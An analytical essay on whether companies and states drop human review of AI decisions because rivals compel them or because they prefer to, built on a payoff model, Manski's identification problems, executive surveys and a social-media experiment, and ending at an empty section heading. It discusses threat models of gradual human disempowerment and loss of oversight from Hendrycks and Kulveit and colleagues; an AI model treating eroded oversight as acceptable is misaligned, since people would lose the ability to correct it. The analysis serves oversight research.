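# Are firms and governments forced by rivals to remove human review of AI, or do they prefer to?

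## The question and the observations that could settle it

Human review is a step at which a person can examine an automated decision and change or stop it before it takes effect. A bank employee who can overrule a credit score performs human review, as does an officer who must approve a target that software has proposed. Delegation means letting the automated system decide or act without that step, or with the step reduced to a formality, as when a clerk approves hundreds of recommendations an hour without time to read them. As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown cheaper and more capable, companies, public agencies and armed forces have had to decide how many of these steps to keep.

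There are two common explanations for why a firm or government removes human review of AI. One is that rivals forced it to, because an organisation that keeps people in charge while its competitors do not will lose customers, contracts or wars. The other is that it would have done so anyway, because reviewers cost money and slow things down. The difference matters because organisations under pressure from rivals should welcome a rule that binds all of them, whereas those that would remove review anyway will resist the rule or work around it.

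### The claim that rivalry forces people out of decisions

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, puts the claim in evolutionary terms. He argues that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, and that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies and states will then copy the designs that serve them best, and those designs will leave people less and less control. In a scenario he labels speculative, people cede more and more decisions to AI, "the driving force will be competition", economic or national, and rivals outcompete any company or country that resists.

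The same paragraph of the scenario also contains a different mechanism. In it, AI systems are cheaper and more reliable than staff. Overseers check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction the organisation removes oversight "in the name of efficiency". Hendrycks's example is a company whose AI has written targeted advertisements from detailed human instructions for a year, until the company realises it could just ask for a new campaign. The example involves no rival, and a monopoly would have the same idea. Later in the paper, Hendrycks describes how AI research moved from chess programs with rules that people could inspect to neural networks that nobody fully understands. He writes that developers have "voluntarily given up this control because of the competition" to build impressive models. The loss of transparency is real, but the claim that competition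 caused it is his interpretation. A researcher with no competitors would also have wanted the method that worked better.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without drawing on biology. They describe humans slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state, with no sudden takeover by a machine. They expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to hand over control, perhaps to the point where they can no longer compete. Countries that rely on people for defence or economic development face the same problem with other countries. But competitive pressure is only one of the reasons the paper gives for replacing people. Minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions add to the cost of human labour, while AI systems are nearly free of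 such costs, so replacing staff can save money even for a firm without rivals. For states, the reasons also include administrative savings and control. AI systems, so long as someone controls them, do not build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which would appeal even to a ruler with no foreign enemies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a national-security version of the argument that competition forces organisations to hand decisions to AI. It argues that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind competitors who accept it, that replacing human managers will seem inevitable because anything else "courts immediate economic disadvantage", and that a modern army without automated systems would be outmatched. The next sentence gives a different explanation, in which control slips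 away through a series of small and apparently sensible decisions, "each justified by time saved or costs reduced". An organisation has reason to save time and reduce costs whether or not it has competitors.

So all three works contain both explanations, often within a page of each other, and none estimates how much review would disappear if only one were true. They are arguments about the future and measure neither the adoption of AI nor the removal of review. A company can adopt AI widely and still keep a person at the end of every process, and it may gain from buying the software but would lose from dismissing the reviewer. Most of the available data concern adoption. A finding that rivals do or do not push firms to adopt AI applies to review only if whatever makes a firm buy the software also makes it stop checking the results.

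### A model with three quantities

Both explanations are claims about what an organisation would do in different circumstances. Competitive compulsion means that an organisation removes review because of what its rivals do or might do, although it would prefer that everyone kept it. Voluntary preference means that the organisation would remove review even if it had no rivals. The presence of rivals therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct, because a firm in a fiercely competitive market may drop review for savings that would have led a monopoly to do the same.

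A small model makes the distinction exact. Let b be the actor's net benefit from removing review, leaving rivalry aside. It equals the wages and delay the actor saves, minus the losses it suffers from errors a reviewer would have caught. Harm to outsiders counts in b only if it comes back to the actor as a fine, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Let G be what the actor gains by removing review while its rival still keeps it, and let L be what the actor loses by keeping review after its rival has removed it. Neither G nor L is negative.

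Take two rivals and count the outcome in which both keep review as zero. An actor that removes review alone gets b + G. An actor that alone keeps it gets −L. If both remove review, neither has an edge over the other and each gets b. Removing review therefore improves the actor's position by b + G if the rival keeps review, and by b − (−L), or b + L, if the rival has removed it. With many rivals, of whom a share p removes review, the gain is the weighted average of the two:

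gain from removing review = b + (1 − p)G + pL

The actor removes review when this sum is above zero. Under preference, b is already positive. Under compulsion, b is negative, but G or L is large enough to outweigh it. Three sets of numbers illustrate the different ways an actor can arrive at removing review.

| | b | G | L | Gain from removing review if the rival keeps it | Gain from removing review if the rival has removed it | Result for each if both remove it (both keep it = 0) |
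|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 | 5 | 5 | +3 | +3 | −2 |
| Assurance game | −2 | 1 | 5 | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Preference | +2 | 5 | 5 | +7 | +7 | +2 |

A prisoner's dilemma is any situation in which each side's best move, taken separately, leaves both worse off. Here, removing review raises a side's payoff by 3 whatever the rival does, so both remove it and end at −2, when they could have had 0 by keeping it.

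In the assurance game, removing review lowers an actor's payoff by 1 if its rival keeps review and raises it by 3 if the rival removes it. Each side therefore keeps review if it trusts the other to do so, and there are two stable outcomes, one where both keep review and one where both remove it. With many rivals, the expected gain from removing review is −1 + 4p, where p is the share of rivals expected to remove it. A firm that expects more than a quarter of its rivals to remove review will remove it too, so a rumour that others are doing so could be enough to lead a whole industry to remove it.

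With b at +2, the gain is at least 2 whatever the values of G, L and p. In the table, G and L are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, so rivalry accounts for 5 of the 7 units that this actor gains. An executive could truthfully report strong competitive pressure, even though the firm would have removed review without it.

People wouldn't normally call every actor with a negative b "forced". A firm that removes review first, to take customers from a competitor that still pays its reviewers, is seeking an advantage. G measures the temptation to do this, and L measures the threat from a rival that does. The definition of compulsion covers both because in either case the firm would prefer that everyone, itself included, kept review. The three works above mostly describe L.

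The model assumes that customers will not pay extra for human review. Where they do, as patients might for a doctor's signature, a firm that drops review loses business, G turns negative, and rivalry favours keeping it. Hendrycks grants that some economic incentives favour safer systems but judges that the desire for performance outweighs them, which is a guess about the sign of G across a very wide range of markets. The model also assumes that the effects of rivalry cancel out when all firms move together, which may not hold under price competition. If every firm in a market saves on reviewers and passes the saving on to customers, none of them is richer, and a firm that would happily have removed review as a monopoly may be indifferent to the change or regret it. Asking what a firm would do without rivals is then different from asking what it would prefer if every firm had kept review,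 and the two questions can have different answers.

### What an outside observer can and cannot infer

A sheltered actor is a monopoly or public body that would lose no customers or territory to a rival by keeping review. For such an actor, G and L are zero, so the formula reduces to b and the actor's choice shows whether b is positive or negative. A monopoly that removes review therefore does so because it prefers to. If it keeps review even though a working replacement is available, removal was probably not worthwhile for it.

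This is the cleanest evidence available without asking anyone, but it concerns b for the sheltered actor. Applying it to competing firms requires an argument that their costs and errors are similar, and there are reasons to doubt this in both directions. A monopoly's customers cannot leave over its mistakes, so it loses less from them. A public agency that has to hand back whatever it saves has little reason to cut costs.

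Another approach is to measure how actors respond to news about their rivals. The reaction slope is the change in an actor's own adoption when it expects more rivals to adopt. In the formula, the gain from removing review changes by L − G as p, the share of rivals that remove it, rises from zero to one. In the prisoner's dilemma L equals G, so the slope is zero. A researcher who told such firms that all their competitors had dropped review would see no response. The researcher might well conclude that rivalry did not matter to them, even though it was their only reason for removing review.

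The slope can be negative. With b = −2, G = 5 and L = 1, the gain is 3 − 4p, so an actor removes review only while fewer than three quarters of its rivals have done so. This is still compulsion by the definition above, because the actor would prefer that everyone kept review. Firms also differ in b, so the size of their average response depends on how many of them are nearly indifferent, but its sign is the sign of L − G.

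A positive response should be more informative. Since G and L are never negative, an actor with a positive b removes review at every value of p. An actor that switches from keeping review to removing it purely because competitors now threaten its business must therefore have had a negative b. In practice, it is hard to isolate that cause, because the same news may also change what the actor believes about b. Studies also tend to measure how much firms adopt, and this can change even in a firm that would have removed review anyway. If b = +2, G = 1 and L = 5, the firm's gain from removing review rises from 3 to 7 as its rivals remove theirs, so it may move faster or spend more. Both difficulties apply to the two experiments in which European firms were told what their rivals were doing.

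That leaves the prisoner's dilemma and the preference case, which look identical from outside. In both, every firm removes review whatever its rivals do, so the slope is zero. They differ only in whether firms would rather everyone kept review or everyone removed it, and no single firm can bring about either outcome.

A firm's behaviour cannot show how it ranks everyone keeping human review of AI against everyone removing it. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006) points out that any choice shows only that the chooser liked the chosen action at least as well as the other feasible ones. It does not show how the chooser ranks the remaining options. For one firm among many, "everyone keeps review" was never a feasible option. While a firm has rivals, the only way to tell whether it is forced to remove review or prefers to is to ask it the joint-outcome question: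 would you rather that everyone kept review, or that everyone removed it?

Firms' own accounts of why they removed human review are weak evidence, because an executive who has just dismissed the reviewers has every reason to blame competitors. Economists long preferred to infer motives from conduct rather than ask about them. But Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, argued that conduct alone had taught economists little about how people and firms influence one another, and called for well-designed experiments and careful questioning of people about their own perceptions. A firm's answer deserves more trust than a survey response if the firm has spent money to back it, for example by lobbying for a binding rule, although firms sometimes support a rule because it will hurt a competitor more.

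### Other reasons why organisations move together

Researchers mostly observe who adopted what, and when. If the firms in an industry all drop review within a year or two, each may have put pressure on the next, or a cheaper or more accurate model may have raised b for all of them at once. If b rises from −2 to +1, they will all remove review at about the same time, even if none of them considers what the others are doing.

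Such common shocks also mean that b can change over time. An organisation that needed a threat from rivals to drop review in one year may want to drop it two years later, when the error rate has fallen. An organisation's own decisions can also change b. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills for tasks that AI may soon take over, and a firm that has lost its experienced reviewers will find review more expensive and less useful than before. It may then sincerely prefer to work without review, even if rivals originally pushed it to do so.

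Manski calls the general difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously cannot tell, without some knowledge of optics, whether the image causes the person to move, the person causes the image to move, or both respond to something else. In groups, the difficulty is distinguishing between endogenous effects, where each member's behaviour depends on how common that behaviour is in the group, and correlated effects, where members behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face a similar environment.

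The algebra is short. In the linear version of Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, carried over to firms, a firm's expected degree of automation equals β times the average in its industry plus γ times z. Here β is the influence of the other firms, and z is a circumstance that acts on the firm directly, say the quality of the AI models on the market. If every firm in the industry faces the same z, then taking the average over all of them gives

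average = β × average + γz, and so average = γz / (1 − β)

The average is 2z when β = 0 and γ = 2, and also when β = 0.5 and γ = 1. An industry's members ignore one another in the first case and strongly influence one another in the second, but both cases produce exactly the same data, so a larger sample does not help tell them apart.

Manski found that the problem could ease under two conditions. The researcher must know beforehand which firms each firm watches, because the data cannot show this. The variables that define the group must also be moderately related to those that directly affect behaviour, because β cannot be identified if one set determines the other or if the two are unrelated. Even if both conditions hold and the researcher can identify β, it is a reaction slope and does not determine the sign of b.

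Mistakes of this type can end up in legal arguments. Manski recounts that in the 1970s economists treated crime rates and punishments in the United States as the joint outcome of a game between criminals and society. Isaac Ehrlich estimated from annual data that one execution might have saved about eight lives, and the Solicitor General cited the study before the Supreme Court. A National Research Council panel then judged the evidence inadequate for any substantive conclusion about whether capital punishment deters.

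One firm can influence another without putting it under competitive pressure. In Manski's classification, one actor's choice can affect another's constraints, expectations or preferences. A rival that automates and cuts its prices changes a firm's constraints by altering what it can earn. If the firm reacts for fear of falling behind, the influence works through the competition channel. The rival's adoption can also change the firm's expectations, since the firm may reason that its competitor would have dropped the system by now if it were hopeless. Reacting because the technology seems to work is the learning channel.

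Suppose a firm estimates b, its net benefit from removing review apart from competitive pressure, at −1 because it fears costly errors. It then hears that a third of its competitors have stopped reviewing and are doing fine, and revises b to +1. It removes review right after hearing about its rivals, as a compelled firm would, but it now prefers removal. A study could separate learning from competitive pressure by varying which company's removal of review the firm hears about. A similar company in a distant market takes no customers from the firm, so if the firm responds to that company's experience, the cause must be something other than competition.

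Sociologists add another motive, legitimacy, which has little to do with profit or information. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations become so alike, and argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main drivers of bureaucratisation. They described three processes: coercive, where governments or other powerful bodies press for conformity; mimetic, where organisations unsure what to do copy others; and normative, where professionals carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next. Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, a podcast episode on the article, distinguishes competitive imitation, which aims to attract customers, from institutional imitation, which seeks legitimacy whether or not it improves performance. The two overlap, because the same summary lists a perception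 of "falling behind" among the coercive pressures, and competition also works through fear of falling behind.

Organisations may copy others to look legitimate, which especially weakens the inference from sheltered actors. A tax office has no competitors, but its director may dislike looking old-fashioned beside the tax offices of neighbouring countries, and that discomfort has the same effect as a small L. The best evidence from sheltered actors therefore comes from early cases, in which an agency or monopoly removed review before any respected organisation had done so.

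Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to move capital towards businesses that scale with AI and away from those that depend on people. If investors rank companies against one another, this pressure is rivalry for capital, and even a listed monopoly with no rival for its customers faces it. If investors only want lower costs, their pressure belongs in b.

It may also be unclear whose b a study measures. A manager whose bonus depends on cutting costs may gain from removing review even if the company loses by it, while a manager who would be blamed for the first bad error may keep review that the company would be better off without. Surveys record the manager's view, which may not match the company's interest. Similarly, a ruler may benefit from officials who cannot disobey even if the country does not.

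Finally, rivalry can remove human review by eliminating the firms that keep it. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually give way to those who do not. Taken literally, this requires nobody to act against their own wishes, because firms that value review keep it and shrink while firms that never cared for it grow. A survey of the surviving firms would find that most prefer to work without review, even though competition had selected them for that preference. Surveying firms early, and including those that have lost ground or closed, would help avoid this bias.

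The following table sets out what one should expect to see under each explanation, with the main ways in which each observation can mislead.

| Observation | Compulsion (b below zero) | Preference (b above zero) | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Asked the joint-outcome question, the actor would rather that everyone kept review | The actor would rather that everyone removed review | Blaming rivals costs nothing; a general question about competitive pressure can draw a yes in both cases |
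| Sheltered actors | They keep review, even where the technology works | They remove review | Copying for legitimacy; investors; costs and errors unlike those of competing firms |
| News about rivals | More removal if L exceeds G, no response if they are equal, less removal if G exceeds L | No change in whether the actor removes review, perhaps a change in how fast | The learning channel; common shocks that reach everyone when the news does |
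| A rule binding everyone to keep review | Support, provided that the actor expects rivals to obey | Opposition, or a search for exemptions | Support from firms that expect the rule to hurt competitors more; opposition from firms that distrust enforcement |

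## What executives say, and the question that surveys leave out

When pollsters ask executives why their firms use AI, the share who name competitors ranges from about a quarter to well over half. Much of the difference comes from how pollsters ask the question.

In a survey by the business-technology site Tech.co, reported in its article *Study* (2025), 58% of businesses using AI said they started because of "pressure from competitors". PYMNTS's *34% of CFOs Say Productivity Is the Top Reason for AI Adoption* reports on a survey of finance chiefs in which only 24% gave staying competitive as their top reason. ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* (2026) covers research by the software firm Orgvue, in which 57% of organisations had deployed AI mainly because their competitors had. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses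 answers from nearly 750 financial executives, and its ranking of motives does not include competitors. All four surveys concern adopting AI, not removing human review.

| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered | How they could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech.co | Tech.co itself | Over 1,000 senior executives and managers at companies with more than 10 employees | Named the sources of pressure to implement AI, apparently more than one if they wished | Competitors 58%, investors 41%, stakeholders 30% |
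| PYMNTS | Its research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence | Finance chiefs of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion; number not stated | Gave one top reason | Output 34%, staying competitive 24%, better decisions 19% |
| Orgvue, in ITPro | Orgvue, a software firm | Organisations in the US, UK, Canada and Australia; number not stated | Exact wording not stated; the report contrasts following competitors with having a strategy | Competitors 57% |
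| Baslandze and colleagues | Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta | Financial executives whose firms had invested in AI | Rated nine motives, plus "other", from 0 to 4 | Production efficiency 2.9, labour productivity 2.7, decision-making 2.7 |

Tech.co's three percentages add up to 129, so some respondents must have given more than one answer, while PYMNTS asked for a single top reason. The two results could therefore describe the same companies. If 58 of every 100 firms feel pressure from competitors, and 24 of those consider it their main reason, the first kind of question will produce 58% and the second 24%.

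Tech.co also asked where the pressure to implement AI was coming from, which assumes that there was some. All three answers it reports name outsiders, so none describes a manager who bought the software to save money. The article then treats sources of pressure as reasons for adopting AI, claiming in its headline that competitors "motivated" 58% of businesses.

Orgvue's result contrasts following competitors with having a strategy, and neither is the same as wanting to save money. A company that copies its competitors without a plan may fear losing customers to them. It may also want to look modern, or assume that its competitors know something it doesn't. Those last two motives, legitimacy and learning, can be mistaken for competitive pressure. Orgvue's chief executive blames failed AI projects on poor workforce design, and his firm has an interest in the finding that companies lack a plan.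 Respondents also had reason to look for an excuse, since 78% of organisations had AI projects that failed or never got beyond the pilot stage.

The academic survey has the opposite fault. The paper includes the questionnaire, which lists nine motives, including reducing costs, developing products and serving customers, but none of them mentions competitors. An executive who had bought AI out of fear of a rival would have had to write that in under "other". The high score for production efficiency doesn't show whether competition was the motive, because a firm losing orders to a cheaper rival and a monopoly seeking higher profit would both want efficiency.

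The ratings also suggest that respondents care about sounding respectable. They rated "improving labor productivity" 2.7 and "reducing labor costs" 2.0, although a firm with flat sales can raise output per worker only by employing fewer people. Some of the gap may reflect sincere answers, since many firms hope to grow. But large firms, which rated cutting labour costs higher than small firms did, also expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026. In the PYMNTS survey, 47% of finance chiefs anticipated headcount reductions.

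PYMNTS found differences between industries. Nearly half of finance chiefs in goods-producing companies named productivity as the main driver, while those in service firms tended to name better decisions and those in technology firms put the most weight on their competitive edge. If that pattern is real, whether firms are under pressure from rivals depends on the industry.

Survey results also depend on who answers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, partly because earlier estimates of AI use were so far apart. The consultancy McKinsey, using a paid internet survey, put adoption at 88% of organisations in 2025, while a US Census survey put it at about 9% in 2024. Timing explains some of that gap. But the Census respondents were often not executives and may not have known what their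 firms used, while paid online panels attract people who falsely claim to be executives. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up more than 80% of such a sample. Their own American and British panels are unpaid, and the organisers recruit members by telephone to confirm who they are.

Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 59% had invested in it during 2025. The comparable figures are 85% in Tech.co's survey, almost a year earlier, and 92% in Orgvue's. Larger firms adopt AI more, which may explain part of the difference, but the two surveys whose respondents blame competitors most also have the highest shares of AI users.

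### Surveys of review itself

Other surveys have asked what happens to human review once AI is in place. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports the largest of these. The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted it for the consultancy Avanade, questioning 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five types of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or could complete whole processes without human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59%, and lowest for tools that write text or code, at 54%.

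This comes closer to measuring delegation, but the category is wide. Acting "within defined rules without routine review" describes both a system that approves small refunds and refers large ones to a clerk, and a system that never refers anything. The figures are also surprisingly similar across very different technologies. Robotic process automation, which repeats scripted office tasks, exists largely so that nobody has to watch each step, yet its figure was 56%, only two points higher than for text generators. Managers may have given a general impression of their firm's AI instead of considering each type separately.

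In the same survey, 87% agreed that AI initiatives need faster authorisation to stay competitive. Authorising an initiative means allowing a project to start, and a company can do that quickly and still have a person check every decision the system makes afterwards, so this is not direct evidence that rivals force firms to remove human review. The statement also combines two claims, that authorisation should be faster and that rivals are the reason, and a respondent who believed only the first would probably still agree. Of those who wanted faster authorisation, 91% also thought that the approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needed to be more effective. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, as both of these do. When respondents had to pick their highest priorities, 26% chose deploying AI as quickly as possible and 45% chose strong governance, access controls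 and responsible use, which was also the more flattering answer.

Review can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Avanade also found that 45% of respondents believed their employees use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable. An employee who skips the check saves himself time, and the firm may not know. Rivals have little to do with this unless they are the reason he has too much work.

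Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a series of surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps on its own, and a production change alters software that customers or staff already use. VentureBeat asked whether organisations let agents make such changes based on automated tests alone, with no human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations that deploy agents said their organisation already allowed this or was building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

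A 19-point fall in one month is large enough to need checking before anyone explains it. The August survey had 140 respondents, or about 118 after excluding the 16% whose organisations had no autonomous agents. Renascence, a secondary site, reports that the July survey covered 108 enterprises. If both had been random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 12 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall.

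Each wave was a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, not a random sample. Plumb considers one difference between the groups: final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because in both months these buyers were more willing than others to drop review, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Among the buyers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

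Plumb also reports that use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same two waves, which gives more reason for doubt. Companies seldom change their tools that fast, and a simpler explanation is that different companies answered. The fall also looks less dramatic when the wave before July is included. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) puts the figure for that wave, apparently from June, at two-thirds of 157 enterprises. If June's respondents were comparable, the sequence is 67%, 75% and 56%, and the drop from June to August is about as large as chance could produce. If June's two-thirds included organisations with no agents, the matching August figure is 47% and the drop is bigger.

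If some of the fall is real, something other than competition probably caused it, since competition between these firms can hardly have eased much between July and August. One candidate is a drop in b, a firm's own net benefit from removing review. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release reported that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests within the past year and then failed in front of a customer, compared with 49% in July. A firm that learns that its tests miss serious errors has reason to keep the reviewer, whatever its rivals do. Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish the cause.

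But a quick reversal doesn't rule out compulsion either. In the assurance game set out earlier, a firm changes its mind when its estimate of the share of rivals removing review falls from 30% to 20%, even though its own costs and errors haven't changed.

The August answers count against the strongest version of the claim, that firms cannot survive if they keep human review. Among organisations with agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards it. The 42% that meant to keep human approval knew, or could have guessed, that some competitors had dropped it. Human review workflows were also the most common answer, at 30%, when respondents were asked which single investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, though the lead over monitoring tools was within the margin of error. These are intentions, which firms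 can easily revise, and some may have done so between July and August.

A similar group of leaders gave nearly unanimous answers to a different question that same summer. *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), published by Caylent, a company that helps businesses run cloud software, reports a Censuswide poll of 200 leaders of American and Canadian organisations with at least 1,000 employees. In the poll, 98% could name conditions under which they would let agents change production systems autonomously, and 2% said no conditions would be enough. Leaders who can imagine a sufficiently reliable system would count among the 98% even if they expected to keep their human reviewers for another decade. VentureBeat asked about the present and the next twelve months, and 35% of all its August respondents ruled the practice out for the foreseeable future.

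Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, estimates that people check 69% of the decisions agents make, a share that Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) reports as more than two thirds. Dynatrace also found that 13% of organisations rely only on fully autonomous agents. In the long term, its respondents expect people to stay involved in about 60% of the work in business applications and half in IT and customer support. These results are compatible with Avanade's, because Dynatrace estimated a share of decisions while Avanade counted managers whose systems can act alone, and a system that can act alone may seldom do so. Neither figure measures whether the checks are thorough or a formality.

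### What students would pay for everyone to stop

These answers don't reveal the sign of b because executives described only what they do, what they plan or whom they blame. Economists studying social media faced the same difficulty. Millions of people use TikTok and Instagram every day, but many complain that they are there only because everyone else is. Their daily use may therefore not show that they are better off for having the apps, even though use would normally be taken as proof of that.

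*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment to separate the two. The paper defines a product market trap as a product whose active users would prefer it not to exist. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiment's design and its results for more than 1,000 American college students.

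The students made choices with money at stake. In one part, a student named the smallest sum she would accept to turn off her Instagram account for four weeks. The experimenter would later draw an offer at random, and the student would receive it only if it was at least the sum she had named. Because the draw set the payment, she couldn't raise it by exaggerating. If she asked for $80 when $50 would satisfy her, she would only risk missing an offer of $60. The researchers checked that participants understood this, and almost all did.

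The experiment had three steps:

1. Each student named a price for leaving the platform alone while everyone else on campus carried on. Users wanted $55 on average to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. About 90% put a positive value on access.
2. Each student named a price for leaving after hearing that the experimenters would ask all other participants at the university to leave too, so that some presumably would. The averages fell to $39 and $37, and about 70% still put a positive value on access.
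3. Each student stated what she would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants at the university to leave together, herself included. Here the sign changed. Users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok turned off for everyone, and $6 for Instagram.

The third step shows that users would, on average, pay to be rid of TikTok if the others left it too. The first step alone would suggest that TikTok was worth $55 a month to them.

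The steps correspond closely to the quantities in the model of human review, if using the platform stands in for removing review. The third step measures b, the value of everyone using the platform compared with nobody using it, which is −$24 for TikTok. The first step measures b + L, what a user gains by staying on when everyone else is there, which is $55. L, the cost of being the only one left out, is therefore about $79. For Instagram, the same subtraction gives $53. These figures are rough because they come from averages and because friends outside the campus stay on the platform throughout. Still, a few questions are enough to estimate both b and L, while behaviour alone gives only their sum.

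People who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more. Among non-users, 83% would pay something to have TikTok turned off on campus, and 56% would do so for Instagram. With non-users included, the average payment rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. The equivalent group here is the firms that still have human review. Tech.co's 58% is a share of businesses that use AI, so it leaves out any firm that has held back from using AI and is worse off for it.

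For comparison, the researchers also asked about Maps, an app with no social side. Only 5% of respondents would rather live in a world without it, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. So the students were not simply hostile to technology or trying to give the answer the experimenters seemed to want. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist, cited by 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

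The experiment's participants were all students, and older people may have less to fear from being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues accept this limitation, but reply that students are heavy users whom policy should consider, and that the effect probably exists elsewhere even if its size differs.

The results for the two platforms are also less alike than the averages suggest. For TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on its existence, but for Instagram only 46% did, so Instagram's negative average depends on a minority with strong feelings. When the researchers asked TikTok users directly, with no money involved, whether they would prefer a world without it, only 33% said yes. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the two measures are highly correlated across individuals. This suggests that both measures identify largely the same people as disliking TikTok most, but it doesn't explain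 the 27-point gap. Some people may welcome four weeks without an app on their campus but not want to abolish it. Firms could likewise give quite different answers about a one-year rule and a permanent one.

A third objection is that some students may want the platform gone because they can't control their own use, not because other people use it. Some did mention addiction. But a student who mainly wanted help with self-control should accept a small sum to quit while others stayed, and the average user asked for about $50.

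Finally, some of the researchers have a stake in the finding because they founded Nomo, a company that arranges for groups to take time away from social media together. They disclose this in the brief.

Their analysis also implies that people who join a platform while it is small mostly like it for its own sake, while those who feel trapped join later, once staying off it puts them at a disadvantage. If the same is true of human review, the firms that drop it first will mostly be those with a positive b, along with some that hope to take customers from slower rivals. A survey done when a third of firms have removed review could then find many willing firms and few compelled ones, and the same survey three years later could find the reverse.

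### A questionnaire for firms

The design carries over to human review with four questions. A survey would have to fix one specific decision, since a company may be eager to stop checking refunds and horrified at the thought of not checking loan approvals. To exclude the learning channel, it should also state the system's error rate and ask respondents to assume that competitors' choices tell them nothing new about it. A version for a lender could begin by defining human review and then ask about the next twelve months:

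1. Suppose that nearly all your competitors have removed human review of these decisions. What is the smallest payment for which your firm would keep it? If your firm would keep it unpaid, what is the smallest payment for which it would remove it?
2. Suppose instead that nearly all your competitors keep human review. What would your answers be then?
3. Suppose that a regulator will enforce one rule on every lender in your market, including you. Would your firm rather that everyone kept human review, or that everyone removed it? What is the most it would pay to get the rule it prefers?
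4. Suppose that your firm had no competitors. Would it keep human review or remove it?

The first answer measures b + L, the second b + G, and the third b. Suppose a lender would need $30,000 to keep review if its competitors had removed it. If they had kept it, the lender would need $10,000 to remove it. It would pay $20,000 for a rule that made everyone keep it. Then b is −$20,000, L is $50,000 and G is $10,000. This lender is in an assurance game, and a believable promise from its competitors to keep review would be enough for it to keep review too.

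The fourth question is needed because, when firms compete on price, the choice a firm would make as a monopoly can differ from the rule it would want for all firms. The main patterns of answers would be interpreted as follows.

| If competitors have removed review | If competitors keep review | Preferred rule for all | With no competitors | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Remove | Everyone keeps | Keep | Compulsion, as in a prisoner's dilemma; only a binding rule helps |
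| Remove | Keep | Everyone keeps | Keep | Compulsion, as in an assurance game; trust between rivals may be enough |
| Remove | Remove | Everyone removes | Remove | Preference; the firm will resist a rule or look for exemptions |
| Remove | Remove | Everyone keeps | Remove | The firm likes the saving but competition takes it away |
| Keep | Keep | Everyone keeps | Keep | Rivalry is too weak to matter for this decision |
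| Any | Any | Everyone removes | Keep | The firm may expect removal to hurt its competitors more, or may have misunderstood |

A firm with the fourth pattern fits both definitions, because it would remove review even if it had no rivals and would also prefer that everyone keep it. A survey with only one of the last two questions would put it in the wrong group.

The students had their own money at stake, but executives answering these questions would not. A researcher could attach real money to the first question by paying a few small firms to keep their reviewers for a month. The third is much harder to test this way because no researcher can bind an industry, and competitors who agreed on how to run their businesses might break competition law. The closest substitute would be to ask firms when a trade body or regulator is about to set such a rule and will take their answers into account,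 although firms would then have a reason to bargain instead of answering honestly.

Without real stakes, the wish to look prudent is a serious problem, because a responsible executive is supposed to say that everyone should keep human review. Asking for an amount helps a little, because a respondent who favours the rule but would pay nothing for it shows that he cares little about it. It would help more to add a comparison like Maps, by asking the same third question about something that hardly anyone regards as a trap, such as payroll software. If a large share of finance chiefs said they wanted every firm to go back to calculating wages by hand, their answers about AI would deserve little trust.

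The researcher would also need to question more than one person in each firm, such as an operations manager and a risk officer, because they may have different stakes in human review.

Existing survey panels could include such questions. The American and British panels that Yotzov and colleagues describe have verified their members' identities and include firms that don't use AI. Baslandze and colleagues asked their executives 19 questions about AI, covering spending, staffing, productivity and the tasks for which AI had been helpful. They did not ask whether a firm would prefer that neither it nor its competitors had used AI.

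## Two experiments that told European firms what their rivals were doing

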